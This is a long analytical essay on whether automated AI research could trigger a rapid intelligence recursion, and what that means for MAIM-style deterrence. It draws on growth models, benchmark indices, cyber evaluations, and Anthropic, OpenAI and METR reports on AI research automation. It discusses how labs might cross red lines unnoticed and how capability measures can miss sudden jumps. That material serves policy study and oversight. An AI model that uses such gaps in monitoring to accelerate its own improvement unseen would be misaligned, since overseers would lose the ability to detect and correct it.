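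The two percentages make that conclusion look more secure than it is. The true figure could be well below 9%, because engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only one part of research. But 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If none of the gain had come in the first eight points and all of it in the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

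The threshold could also move. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but it also lists a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model and puts the gain at tenfold a year. If the newer figure replaces the older one and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and there are signs of this too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months.

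Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They think an acceleration could fizzle out in several ways, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is best read as evidence that an explosion was probably not under way in mid-2026, and as much weaker evidence about 2027.

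The more lasting result for deterrence is that full automation and self-sustaining acceleration are separate events. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, or it could reach self-sustaining acceleration while people still did part of the work. If the red line were set at full automation, crossing it would be a false alarm in the first case and would come too late in the second.

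### Chips, experiments and growth spurts

AI systems that do research also need computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If experiments and thinking are poor substitutes for each other, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

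Amdahl's law can show how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory spends 20% of a project's time running experiments that nobody can speed up. Even if AI takes over everything else and works 100 times as fast, the laboratory becomes only about five times as fast. It would have crossed the red line, since no people would be involved, but the last step would not have brought a sharp acceleration.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, any of them could run experiments that once took a data centre. However, they concede that researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, in which case useful experiments will need more computing power as those models grow. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of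 chips, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the leading attempt inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, and a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead.

Training poses another problem because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that their laboratory could not use until it built more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that this dependence on scale may partly reflect incentives, since companies that expected bigger computers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited them.

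AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on the parts AI cannot yet improve. The spurts would probably come in work that takes few resources to test, such as making existing code run faster, rather than in work that takes many, such as designing a new model architecture.

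A run of spurts would make it hard for a rival government to decide when to act, because each would look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. If the government sabotaged a laboratory at the first sharp acceleration, it might be attacking a process that was about to stop by itself. But it might ignore a fourth spurt after watching three die away. Cunningham and colleagues offer no way to tell, when an acceleration begins, whether it will last.

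### Three accounts without a decisive moment

Other writers doubt that there will be a distinct last stage. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it. Companies will already be benefiting from the mediocre AI, so its successor will add to a process that is under way. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times the usual rate.

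On Christiano's view, the critics are right that there would be no obvious day to act. But rivals would also see enormous economic effects before anyone had superintelligence, so they would have plenty of warning.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a different process in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to automate research through many separate services, each with a limited job. One might write code, another design experiments and another test the results. Together they could speed up AI research, and so improve themselves, without anybody building a single system that rewrites itself. People could continue to direct the work.

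This is a harder case for MAIM than Christiano's. If companies sell research services to each other and copy each other's improvements, the industry can feed its own growth even though no laboratory could do so alone. A saboteur would have no single project to attack and, if people kept directing the work, no full automation to object to. But the leading developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their best methods to themselves, and the more they do so, the more the feedback loop runs inside a few companies that a rival could target.

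Ordinary commerce can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data that produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without automated research. They regard these effects as plainly happening already within individual companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. But companies would make the investment at every step anyway, so this is the purest form of the critics' claim that economic AI could lead all the way to superintelligence.

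*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an explosion in software alone from slower-starting ones that also involve chip technology and chip production. According to the paper, the software version would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while the version that involves the whole supply chain would spread it across many countries and industries. If so, the supply-chain version, which is the hardest to tell apart from commerce, is also the least likely to give a single state control.

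Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of a sudden leap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and they expect each stage to have its own speed limits. They think much of what an AI would need to know can come only from use in the real world, where tests are slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

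Their argument is strong on the economy but weaker on what governments fear most, because a state could use an AI to break into an opponent's military networks without widespread adoption. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, which suggests how both views could be partly right. Progress might accelerate in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, while medicine, management and most of the economy changed at roughly the normal pace. The narrow skills could later spill over into other areas, for instance if an AI discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples. Until then, a government that judged the danger from economic statistics could miss an acceleration inside the laboratories.

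### Weeks, months or years

How long an intelligence recursion would take matters as much as whether it would happen. David Abecassis has argued that it could be over in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They reply that even if recursion is too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections MAIM calls for could help states enforce an earlier one.

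The disagreement is largely about two numbers in the feedback model, r and the time software takes to double at the moment when AI takes over. Eth and Davidson use one month for that first doubling, as an illustration. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the model goes to infinity after about 81 days. If r is 1.4, Epoch's figure for image recognition, that takes about five and a half months. If the first doubling instead takes six months, close to their estimate of the recent pace, the model goes to infinity after 16 months when r is 3 and after nearly three years when r is 1.4.

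The model gives an answer in weeks only if the first doubling is extremely short. If that doubling takes three days and r is 3, the model reaches infinity in about eight days. The calculation leaves out the training time for each new model, which Eth and Davidson say could be months. They think AI might find ways to shorten training, but an explosion lasting a week would require eliminating nearly all of that delay. Months or years therefore seem more likely than weeks, unless software can improve a great deal without new training runs. Real systems would also hit physical limits long before infinity. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated researcher from superintelligence, so the figures indicate how fast progress would be but not when superintelligence would arrive.

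Forecasters have been cautious about a large acceleration. In a METR study of August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was predicting full automation and the others a change of pace, so a person could consistently believe that AI will soon be able to do all AI research and that progress will not become three times as fast.

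### What a four-month lead is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. The value of a lead that size depends on how fast the leader's research progresses.

Suppose the follower is four months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same stage, the leader has spent four months at the new speed and made as much progress as would have taken 40 months at the old speed. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, it stays four months behind, but the gap in capabilities is ten times as large as before.

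Amdahl's law shows how such a gap could open during ordinary automation. If progress is proportional to research speed, a four-month lead is worth about 8 months of progress at the old pace when AI does half the work, 37 months when it does 90%, and 200 months when it does 99%. These figures ignore diminishing returns, so the later ones are surely too high, but the lead clearly becomes worth more as AI does more of the work. A government that only tracked how many months behind it was would see no change, even as the lead became far more dangerous.

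Because the gap between rivals matters more than any threshold, Delaney sees a trade-off in the speed of a takeoff. A rival may not see a very fast takeoff coming, but a very slow one may never put the leader far enough ahead to dominate. With only a twofold speed-up, a four-month lead is worth eight months, which a capable follower might cope with. MAIM is most useful between these extremes, where a recursion is slow enough to notice and fast enough to be worth sabotaging. The feedback model can produce such a takeoff, lasting months to years, but with slightly different inputs the takeoff fizzles.

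The follower could also narrow the gap without an attack, by stealing the leader's models. Delaney points out that China might expect to catch up this way even deep into an intelligence explosion, though with fewer chips it might struggle to compete using the same software. A four-month lead is worth 40 months of progress at the old pace only if the follower has to develop the models itself. If it could copy each new model within two weeks and had the chips to run it, the gap would shrink to about five months of old-pace progress, and it would have little reason to risk a war over the leader's data centres.

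## Capability measurements: whether useful AI and AI that can do AI research come apart

To judge whether a rival's four-month lead had become dangerous, a government would need some measure of what the rival's AI could do. Existing measurements can show whether progress so far has come in steps, but not how a future recursion would unfold. They also provide evidence on whether a company can make AI good at commercial work without making it good at AI research, a question the growth models leave out. If the two skills always improve together, a rule that permits one and forbids the other has to be based on something other than what a model can do.

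### From test scores to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and it stops being informative once the best models complete nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that Cunningham and colleagues used, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula behind the index, which appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing:

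expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores change as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force the index to rise smoothly.

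The best score has still risen fairly smoothly, by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024 by Epoch's estimates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the clearest change to April 2024, when the rate of growth rose by 90%, which implies a rate of about eight points a year before then. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Later scores fit the faster trend. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's September 2026 model at 166, a rise of 12 points in nine and a half months, or about 15 a year.

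METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, the figure was 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024. But a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so this measure could not have shown any jump since then.

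The 2024 acceleration fits the critics' argument. It nearly doubled the field's rate of progress, and it seems to have come from techniques that several companies adopted to improve their products. It is hard to see which laboratory a rival could have singled out to punish, or on what day.

A change of pace also takes time to confirm. The uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, or about seven points. A year of progress at the new rate exceeds a year at the old rate by about the same amount, so the faster trend would take roughly a year to stand out from the uncertainty about a single model. If recursive self-improvement tripled today's rate, the change would stand out in about three months, provided that outsiders could test the models.

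### Why a single test can leap

Individual benchmarks can rise far more abruptly than the index. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks with different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. If the index rose steadily by 15 points a year, models would make this gain in under a year on ARC-AGI but would need more than two years on WeirdML.

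The difference comes largely from how test designers choose their questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive to small improvements, but only within a narrow range of ability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a larger range with less precision.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, is the most dramatic example. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how few actions the model needs. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to figures that ARC Prize, the test's creator, revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

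If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, this rise would have required about 28 index points, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, but it took less than six months. Either the newer test has a much steeper slope, or models gained this skill much faster than other skills.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. Scores can therefore rise sharply as soon as models become able to work out the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than a person even when it solved a game. It calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capabilities but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real work.

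The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's models. When ARC Prize used a second harness, with OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories, the score was 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the model was the same in both tests. Better memory management, which a company might add just to please its customers, raised the score by 37 percentage points. If a red line were set at a benchmark score, a developer could cross it without training a new model.

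Anthropic's models also appear to have improved sharply in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in mid-2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so the jump was much larger for Anthropic than for the industry. Epoch corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so the two Claude scores may come from different versions of the test.

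### Steps that the index would miss

The index has the opposite weakness, because a leap in one skill barely moves a measure that draws on many. As a rough example, if a skill that accounts for a tenth of the evidence suddenly improved by 20 points, the index would rise by about two points, or seven weeks of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so cybersecurity counts for even less. A government that relied on the index could miss a sudden gain in a skill with obvious military uses.

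In principle, the method can detect a general acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists this as one use and mentions automated AI research as a possible cause. In a shorter Epoch AI post with the same title, the researchers acknowledge that they tested only a simple case with a single breakpoint, and that a real acceleration might be more continuous. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would be even harder to identify.

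Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may have been a jump in general capability. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses index scores from Anthropic to argue that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and raises the possibility that a faster trend had begun. But the September score of 166 lies close to the older trend, which is evidence against a faster one. A rival that treated the spring result as the start of an explosion would probably have been wrong.

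### Whether skills rise together

AI models that do well at one kind of task usually do well at others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis reverse the last two figures, but they are close either way.)

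However, much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, which would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older. For the proposed line, it matters more whether models of the same age can be good at one skill without being good at another.

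The two capabilities separate a little. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Astra's mathematics score is 170, six points above its software score, a gap equivalent to about five months of progress. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have been stronger at software than their general scores would suggest and weaker at mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point in two recent models. Companies can evidently end up with models that favour one skill, but the difference amounts to months of progress. These indices can't show whether the skills are diverging over the years, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the general pace.

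The correlations between benchmarks are consistent with David Abecassis's claim, in his essay for MIRI, that training a model in programming also makes it better at AI research. But they don't test the claim, since a bigger training run could improve both skills without either one causing the other. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would take two copies of a model, give one extra training in programming, and compare both on AI research tasks.

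GDPx, a November 2026 benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes somewhat closer. Its 206 tasks cover eleven fields, with AI self-improvement and software engineering counted separately. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, so a model can lead overall without being the best programmer. But the important case for the proposed line is a model that is excellent at programming and poor at AI research, and an overall ranking doesn't show whether such a model exists.

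There is also some evidence that the best model for office work isn't always the best for scientific work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for several models released in autumn 2026. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research by AI agents, Astra scored 68.1% and Carbon 64.8%. The gap on the science test is small, and neither test measures AI research directly.

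### Cyber skill as a by-product

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of commercial training producing a military capability. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model's cyber skills reportedly came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check this, since they don't know everything that went into the training. If the article is right, ordinary commercial development produced something that armed forces would value, without a weapons project that a rival could object to.

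*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend, but that it was unclear whether a faster one had begun.

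Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a combined index of cyber benchmarks to place Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The gain was clear in exploiting known software vulnerabilities but less clear in finding new ones, partly because earlier models were already good at finding them and partly because companies began spending much more on the search at the same time. Whether there was a jump therefore depends on the skill, even within one field.

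The cyber example is the best support for Abecassis's claim. Coding, reasoning and autonomous work are also much of what AI research requires, so training that produced cyber skill by accident could well produce research skill too. But a computer can quickly check whether an attack on a test system has worked, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing. The analogy is therefore more convincing for the engineering side of AI research than for choosing what to study.

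Anthropic separates commercial use from dangerous use by controlling access. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Paying customers get Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. These controls may protect the public from criminals, but they would do little to reassure a foreign government, because Anthropic can use the model without the safeguards.

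### Specialized systems and research judgement

A company can still build AI that is commercially valuable but useless for AI research, such as a system that only reads medical scans. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialized models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. This helps defenders of the line, because a state could permit systems like the scan reader without much worry. But it also creates a problem for them, because a system specialized in AI research might score low too.

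General models are also starting to beat specialized ones at the tasks the specialized ones were built for. On RoboDojo, a simulated test with a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and Hindustan Times reports that it outperformed most AI systems built to control robots. It improved even on robot tasks that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do. If this happens in more fields, a policy of allowing only specialized economic AI would mean giving up more and more economic value.

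AI models' skills remain uneven, which makes them hard to compare with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. For that reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability scale with four. A red line at "the level of a human researcher" would have the same problem, because a model could be far above that level in some respects and below it in others.

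Learning from experience has been one of AI's weaker areas. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to improve through repeated attempts. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3, which also requires learning by interaction, so the weakness may already have shrunk.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that performance on real work lags behind test scores. Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Epoch is a research organization, so the result suggests that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at research. It doesn't establish that the models fell short because they lack judgement, and analysing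 the AI industry is different work from designing a new model.

For now, such shortfalls give laboratories a practical reason to keep people in the research process, which helps distinguish AI-assisted research from a recursion. But most employers want AI that can meet an employee's standard, so AI companies have a strong commercial reason to fix the same weaknesses, whether or not they intend to automate AI research.

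## Company records and experiments: how far AI research is automated

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their AI research their own systems do. These figures are among the most direct public evidence of how near a laboratory is to an intelligence recursion, but the companies chose the definitions and made the measurements themselves. They also have an interest in the results. High figures attract investors, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history. Low figures help a company stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy.

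### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers listed more than sixty tasks that go into developing AI at a leading company, such as catching problems during a training run. They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
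|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Looks things up, helps with brainstorming, polishes text | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
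| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is Anthropic's name for level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. A person still asks for the work, supervises it and approves the result, much as a manager does with a capable employee.

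Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. The models may rate Claude's work too generously, and written records may leave out corrections made in conversation. If the bias was the same in both months, it would affect the level more than the trend, so the rise is probably more reliable than the 26% figure.

Even if the rise is accurate, it does not show that Claude suddenly became better at research. The index counts how much work has passed a threshold, and many tasks may have been just below it in February. A modest improvement could then have moved a quarter of the work from level 3 to level 4, just as a small improvement can sharply raise scores on a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard.

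Two measurements are also too few for a forecast. If Claude's share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, Claude will lead all the work in early 2028. If the share follows an S-curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it will pass 90% by February 2027. In either case, people would still approve the results.

The definition of the scale's top level matters most for the proposed red line, and Epoch AI and Anthropic define that level differently. Epoch AI allows "little or no" human involvement at level 5. According to Mint, Anthropic requires an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without any human involvement. A laboratory where a manager skimmed a weekly summary might meet the first definition but not the second.

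Epoch AI also warns that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over to set off an intelligence explosion. Some human tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems might not need to write each other memos. Future systems might also make progress by methods unlike today's research, which a list of current human tasks would not include.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, the company met a deadline it had set the previous autumn.

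According to the records, the median researcher by agent use made only modest use of AI coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 of AI use a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Before June, agents in the research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour.

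eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If somebody sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps the best answer, all four count toward the figure.

OpenAI's data on human help is more informative. Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human still intervened at least once. If a three-day project consisted of four such tasks, and agents had a 50% chance of completing each one without help, they would complete the whole project without help about 6% of the time. Real tasks aren't independent, and some interventions may have been unnecessary, but the calculation suggests why OpenAI's definition includes human direction.

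Researchers choose what to delegate. If they learn what agents do well and give them more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out cases with uncertain results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

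OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But the amount an agent writes is a poor measure of its influence over decisions. An agent may need thousands of lines to build an experiment and only one sentence to recommend it, so AI could be shaping many decisions even if planning is a tiny share of its output.

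### More code, and how much more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports an eightfold rise in daily code output.

Research has almost certainly not become eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a post on what the eightfold figure implies, and a simple case from the discussion of it shows the difficulty. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding and half on everything else, and every idea needs the same amount of both. Even if AI made coding instant, she could investigate only twice as many ideas, and so produce only twice as much code.

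Anthropic's staff must therefore be using code in ways they didn't before. They might be testing ideas that were once not worth the effort, or running a quick experiment instead of thinking for an afternoon. This extra code is useful, but presumably less useful on average than the code they would have written anyway. How much research has sped up depends on how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

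More code also creates more work for people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this an example of Amdahl's law. So people can still set the pace of the work even when AI writes a high share of the code.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

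That result is for tools that are now well out of date. In a follow-up, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. On a larger scale than before, developers also didn't want to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have to do without it. The follow-up therefore probably missed some of the work where AI helped most, and such experiments will become harder to run as the tools improve.

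The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

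Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and the developers in the 2025 trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

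### A faster pace at Anthropic

A rival cares most about whether this help makes the models improve faster. Anthropic has been cautious about this in public. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

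In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outside researchers from METR then examined Anthropic's AI research and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

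METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices produced results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

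Unreleased models also affect the result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The omission of unreleased models helps explain why the best public scores in September were close to the older trend.

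METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that it was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. The pace of progress could therefore have roughly doubled without AI alone doubling it, which would reconcile METR's finding with the Opus 5.5 system card.

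Timing and exaggeration probably explain much of the gap between a pace of 1.9 times and employees' sense that they are 12 times as productive. The twelvefold figure comes from users of the newest internal model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year in which staff mostly worked with weaker ones. Amdahl's law could also account for the gap if the work that AI speeds up makes up only about half of what determines the pace, but METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, which makes this explanation less likely.

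There are two reasons not to treat METR's conclusion as settled. First, it applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani report that METR acknowledged progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Second, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying mainly on METR's judgement.

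In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic may not have recognized this at the time, even though its staff had every relevant record.

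### What agents produce without researchers

None of these figures measure how good the research would be with less human involvement. AI can reproduce existing work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic notes that they were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

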